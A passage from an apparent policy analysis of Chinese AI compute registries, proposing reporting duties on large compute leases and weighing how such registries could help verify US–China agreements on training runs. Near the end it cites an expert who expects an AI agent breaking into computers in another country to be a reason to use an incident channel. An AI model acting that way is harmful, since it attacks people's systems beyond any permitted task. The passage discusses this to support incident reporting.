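The first three are mostly changes to data formats, which MIIT could put into the nodes' specifications. The channel needs an agreement between two agencies. The suspension power is the hardest to establish legally, because Chinese ministries generally can't create such powers through a notice. The State Council would have to issue a regulation, or the legislature would have to pass a law.

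The reporting duty should also apply to every licensed seller of AI computing, whether or not it uses a node. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the duty by signing directly with a cluster's owner, which the largest customers already prefer to do.

### An order of 10 million card-hours

Suppose a reseller rents 5,000 cards, each as fast as Nvidia's H100, from a data centre for 2,000 hours, or 83 days. At 13 yuan per card-hour, the 10 million card-hours would cost 130 million yuan.

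Under present rules, the communications administration could check that both companies have licences, and the node might record that 5,000 cards are busy. Neither the licence check nor the node's record would show the reseller's customer, a small software company. The CAC would learn of the project only if that company later applied to launch a public service.

Under the five changes, the reseller has to enter the software company's code. At 60 percent utilisation, the leased cards could perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the node notifies the CAC on the day of signing. The CAC asks the company what it intends to run, whether it is training a general-purpose model, and how it will test the result. The job can start in the meantime, because after ten days the company will have used only 12 percent of its card-hours.

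If the company is simulating weather, the CAC can confirm that with a few documents and close the case. If it is training a language model and has a sensible plan for testing it, the CAC can ask to see the results before release. At a more typical utilisation of 40 percent, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP on day 59, so specialists would have almost two months to study the plan.

If the company doesn't answer, or turns out to be a shell, the communications administration can suspend the job. A ten-day pause would cost 15.6 million yuan in rent for idle cards, or 12 percent of the bill. That is enough to make most customers answer a letter, but too much for officials to suspend jobs as a routine precaution. The rules would also have to specify who pays if the suspicion proves wrong. In my view, the state should pay, because officials who spend public money on a pause have a reason to be careful.

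Splitting the order equally among four sellers wouldn't help the company much, because the second lease would take the running total past the trigger. But if the order were for the slower cards in Xiamen's sample data, even the full amount would stay below the trigger, and the node would correctly send no notice.

### Objections

The number of false alarms looks manageable. If the public market sold about 1.4 billion card-hours in 2025, no more than about 300 customers could have reached the trigger at 4.7 million card-hours each, even if every card had been as fast as an H100 and small customers had bought nothing. The market has grown since, but even if it tripled, the maximum would be about 900, and the true number would be much lower. Most notices would probably concern companies running models for users, and those companies could explain their computing use once a year.

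Trade secrets are a more serious worry. The notice would contain no code or data, but a competitor would want to know that a company had just rented 5,000 cards for three months. Some node operators also sell computing power, so the end-user field should go into the communications administration's monitoring system, where the operators can't read it. The risk would then be roughly that of filing a tax return. The effect on privacy would be small, because the customers above the trigger are organisations and nobody would read users' requests.

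Some customers would leave the platforms if only the platforms had to report. A surveillance duty would also make it harder for MIIT to persuade providers to join, which it has spent years trying to do. Attaching the duty to the telecoms licence mostly solves this, since leaving the platform would no longer avoid the report. A customer could still rent chips abroad, where Chinese licence rules don't bind the seller, but the slower connection and the rules on moving data out of the country would discourage many.

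The same reply doesn't work for companies that own their clusters, because they have no seller to report them and no licence to lose. The duty would fall on a start-up that rents 5,000 cards but not on a technology giant that owns 50,000, which is unfair and, worse, misses the developers who matter most. The government could fix this by making reporting a condition of the energy review for large sites, or by copying the European approach and placing the duty on the developer. Either would be a far bigger reform than adding a field to a lease, but without one of them I think this objection stands.

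The objection about state control stands too. The CAC examines models partly for political content, which is why companies file lists of blocked keywords. If it could also have a customer's computing power suspended, it could stop an unwelcome model before anyone had used it. The safeguards of a narrow legal ground, written reasons and a ten-day limit depend on courts being willing to overrule security agencies, which Chinese courts rarely do. Sending the notices to a technical institute with no role in censorship would be better, though the institute would still answer to the same government. Officials already have some of this power because they can informally pressure any data centre. A formal procedure would at least record who gave the order and why, but it would also make such orders much easier to give.

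## Whether national registries can help verify agreements between states

States have no agreement to limit large training runs or to notify one another of them. Under such an agreement, each side would first declare its computing power, and China's census and platforms already collect much of what a declaration would contain. A rival government would have to judge how far to trust China's figures, because it can't order a data centre in China to open its records, as Chinese officials can.

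### Three steps of verification

Arms control offers a model. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, each side regularly gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers with a unique code for each, and could make up to 18 inspections a year to compare the list with the weapons. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, cite those inspections as a precedent for data centres. An agreement on training runs would need three steps:

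1. Each government declares its large computing sites and the chips in them.
2. The others check that the declared chips exist and that the list leaves nothing out.
3. They check what the chips did.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem a little differently. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of computing power comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. The paper covers only jobs that occupy thousands of AI chips for months, which spares smaller users. The Chinese instruments contribute something to every step, though never enough to complete it:

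| Step | What the Chinese instruments offer | What another government would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Declare sites and chips | Census answers, compute identifiers | Serial numbers of single chips, military sites |
| Check the list | Energy inspections, comparison of several platforms | Access, and evidence the declaring government doesn't control |
| Check what the chips did | Xiamen's hourly utilisation and contracts, logs under Shenzhen's draft | Proof that the records are genuine and cover every job |

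For the first step, the census would be a better basis than the service platform, which covers perhaps 14 percent of AI capacity and few private clusters. The compute identifier is too coarse for the inspections Wasil and colleagues propose, in which inspectors compare the identifiers of individual chips with a declared inventory, because the Chinese code can stand for a whole cluster. An inspector who knows only that the Gansu company should have 1,000 cards can count them, but can't tell whether the company borrowed half of them for the inspection.

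Inspectors can often use serial numbers to detect missing cards from a small sample. Suppose an owner declares 10,000 cards at a site and has secretly moved 500 of them elsewhere. An inspector who looks for 100 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner moved only 100 cards, the chance is 63 percent.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

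Sampling doesn't help find a cluster that isn't on the list. To detect one, Wasil and colleagues describe five kinds of evidence that a government can gather without its rival's permission: satellite and infrared images, data on electricity use, customs records, large payments, and reports from insiders. They also suggest that a cheating state could respond by building underground, putting the data centre inside a power plant, buying through shell companies, or using chips made at home, which never pass through customs.

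A rival could also estimate how many AI chips China has imported and made, and compare the total with the declaration. This can expose cheating on a very large scale, but it could easily miss a single forbidden training run. If the estimate were off by 5 percent, about 130 EFLOPS could be missing from the declaration without arousing suspicion, enough for four simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Even an error of 1 percent would leave room for eight runs of 10^25 FLOP.

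Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information only as supplements to stronger methods. For hidden sites, they rely more on information from staff. A large run needs many staff for months, and any of them might talk to a foreign government or contradict a colleague in an interview. This approach could start soon because it requires no new technology, but nobody knows how well it would work against a state that chose its staff for their loyalty.

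Domestic records could make such a deception harder to keep up. A government hiding a large cluster would have to leave it out of the census and the energy reviews, and probably alter the electricity bills too. Records that predate an agreement are especially useful because officials made them before there was a treaty to violate. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, international inspectors used old operating records of its enrichment plant to check how much material it had produced.

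China could preserve this value without revealing the census by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it each year, a short code that software calculates from the whole file. Nobody could reconstruct the census from the code. If China later disclosed the file under an agreement, anyone could recalculate the code and see whether the contents had changed. Officials therefore couldn't rewrite answers undetected once they knew what inspectors were looking for, though the fingerprint wouldn't show that the original answers were true.

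### Checking what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features in the chips that record what they run;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use or other physical signals;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

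The third layer checks whether the jobs a site declares account for all its computation. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of those jobs on a separate cluster to see whether they get the same results, while sensors estimate the site's total computation. Suppose the sensor estimate for a 10,000-card site is 9 × 10^24 FLOP over 26 days, but its declared jobs add up to 6 × 10^24. A third of the estimated work is then unexplained. But if the estimate could be wrong by 20 percent, the site could hide 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the discrepancy would still fall within the margin of error.

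Xiamen's utilisation figures and contracts could supply the declared side of this account but not the independent side, because the computing centre produces them with its own software.

The hardware for the first three layers isn't ready. Baker and colleagues, whose working paper had not gone through peer review, expect that states could get around these layers until there is much more research and testing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often substitute for the missing technology. Inspections would require a lot from both Chinese and American security agencies. At New START's pace of 18 inspections a year, visiting each of China's 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips once would take almost three years.

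### Evaluators that a rival could trust

China's third-party evaluators can't verify an agreement for a foreign government. The best-placed ones belong to MIIT, whose own compliance would be in question. The regulator in the Gujarat trial wanted accurate readings, but in a treaty dispute the regulator, the evaluator and the data centre might all be under orders to give the same false answer. The US government would learn very little from a clean CAICT report, and the Chinese government would have equally little reason to believe an American institute.

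For a national registry to help verify an agreement, the other state needs some control over the checks. Independence from the seller, the main concern in a domestic market, isn't enough. The other state could choose the site at short notice and send its own inspectors. Brazil and Argentina have done something similar since the early 1990s through a joint nuclear agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants.

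The two sides would also need equipment that both had examined. Baker and colleagues suggest devices that both governments vet and small clusters that both can guard, so that inspectors can rerun part of a job without taking the model or the data. They also warn that careless verification could leak secrets and concentrate power, which is another reason to leave small users out.

Under such an arrangement, Chinese evaluators could still develop the speed tests, prepare the inventories and train staff to receive inspectors. If CAICT published its test procedures in full, a foreign team could repeat the tests on cards it chose itself, and the result would no longer depend on CAICT's reputation.

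### Computing power rented abroad

China's platforms are meant to connect resources in China, so a Chinese developer that rents 3,250 H100s in Malaysia for 90 days can reach 10^25 FLOP without appearing on any of them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that such rentals grew because American export controls stopped companies based in China from buying the most advanced chips but seemed to let them rent the same chips elsewhere.

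In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule which it said was meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

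The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of speed in American export law. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent utilisation, those chips would take almost 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP.

The rule's limit also applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that each rent 500 H100s to Chinese customers are below the limit if they operate separately, but above it if a common scheduler joins them. It is less clear how the limit applies if five unconnected owners each rent 700 chips to one customer, who then trains a single model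 across all five sets of chips with a method such as DiLoCo.

Under the rule, BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre won't provide this information.

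Courts may narrow the rule. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clearer authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's powers. BIS now says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

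BIS wrote the rule to deny China computing power, and a job's purpose hardly matters under it, except that commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Even so, the customer records could fill a gap in a Chinese declaration, because they show who rents American chips outside China, while the census shows who has chips inside it. American export law doesn't cover the finished model, however. The same rule repealed a control on exporting the parameters of advanced models, which the government had never enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

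Host countries could supply a second record of the same rentals. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. An agreement could require both the host country and the developer's home country to declare each large lease. Inspectors could then compare the entries, as statisticians compare one country's exports with another's imports.

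Chinese firms also sell computing power and tokens abroad. In June 2026 CAICT and several companies started a programme to help them do so, National Business Daily reported. When a foreign company buys tokens from a model in Shanghai, it uses chips that the Chinese census should already include, but the company's own government may not know about the purchase. An agreement on training could exclude most of these sales, but an agreement restricting the use of dangerous models would have to cover them.

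### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require advanced chips sold abroad to confirm their own location, but it does not appear to have become law. The November rule relies on customer records instead. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to confirm where its chips are.

Nvidia's method uses timing to limit how far away a chip can be. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent came from no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This could roughly confirm an entry in a register, for instance that a chip is in Gansu and not in a hidden cluster 3,000 kilometres away. It does not identify who is using the chip or for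 what.

Wasil and colleagues warn that an owner might modify the chip or fake its location. Political distrust is probably a larger obstacle. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, after American politicians had called for tracking features. China is unlikely to accept a location check that an American company controls, and Huawei's chips would need a system that Americans could trust. A jointly vetted design might satisfy both countries, but it would not cover the millions of chips already in use unless engineers could add it to them.

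### What international standards would add

MIIT wants its interconnection standards to spread beyond China. The action plan calls for international standards that would make China the world leader in interconnection technology, and for research institutes and industry associations to promote a "Chinese solution" abroad. One venue is the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. China Telecom led the drafting of the agency's Recommendation Y.2501, a framework for computing-power networks approved in 2021. Such recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law.

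The other route is infrastructure. According to Ginger River Review, Liu Yunjie's article in Qiushi proposed extending China's computing network to the Global South and to partner countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas construction programme. This is one scientist's proposal, though Qiushi is the Party's leading theoretical journal.

On an optimistic view, national registries could be the start of a shared vocabulary for verification. If many countries already described their data centres in the same way, negotiators would have less to argue about on matters such as number formats and double counting.

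A sceptic would answer that China wants customers, and the documents support that reading of its motives. The plan discusses technological leadership and industry, and CAICT's export programme is openly commercial. None of these documents mentions verification or AI safety. Countries that build their platforms to Chinese specifications will also find it easier to buy Chinese equipment and services.

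Common definitions would help states verify an agreement, but negotiators don't need a global industry standard to get them. Arms-control treaties define their own terms, and an annex of a few pages could specify a number format, a speed test and a rule for counting clusters. The United States would also be reluctant to base a security agreement on a standard it saw as a Chinese export. So far, market aims are enough to explain China's standards work. It would start to look relevant to safety if China proposed registry fields for the end user or accumulated operations, or offered to let foreign experts test the entries.

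### The US–China dialogue

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI", but the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are otherwise nearly identical. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

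On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, named the topics he expected: how to test advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command, and alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) does not mention computing power among them.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The clearest result was an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which Bessent described afterwards in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump said they had also agreed that minimal safeguards would be a good thing. Asked what these were, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, on the Romanian news site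 Realitatea. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Neither government appears to have reported a separate session of the dialogue.

Computing power was a source of conflict that week. The remote-access rule took effect on the day the two presidents met, and China's Commerce Ministry had already threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. As long as Washington is using information about Chinese customers to cut off their supply, Beijing has a strong reason not to hand over a list of its data centres.

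The incident channel is a more likely place to start. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic systems for companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to share. He expected one reason for using the channel to be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country.

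If the agent ran on rented chips, officials would have to find out quickly who was using them. A Chinese node that recorded the end user of each lease could provide that name without disclosing the rest of the register. American investigators could then compare the name with their own evidence of the attack to get a first indication of how reliable the Chinese records are.
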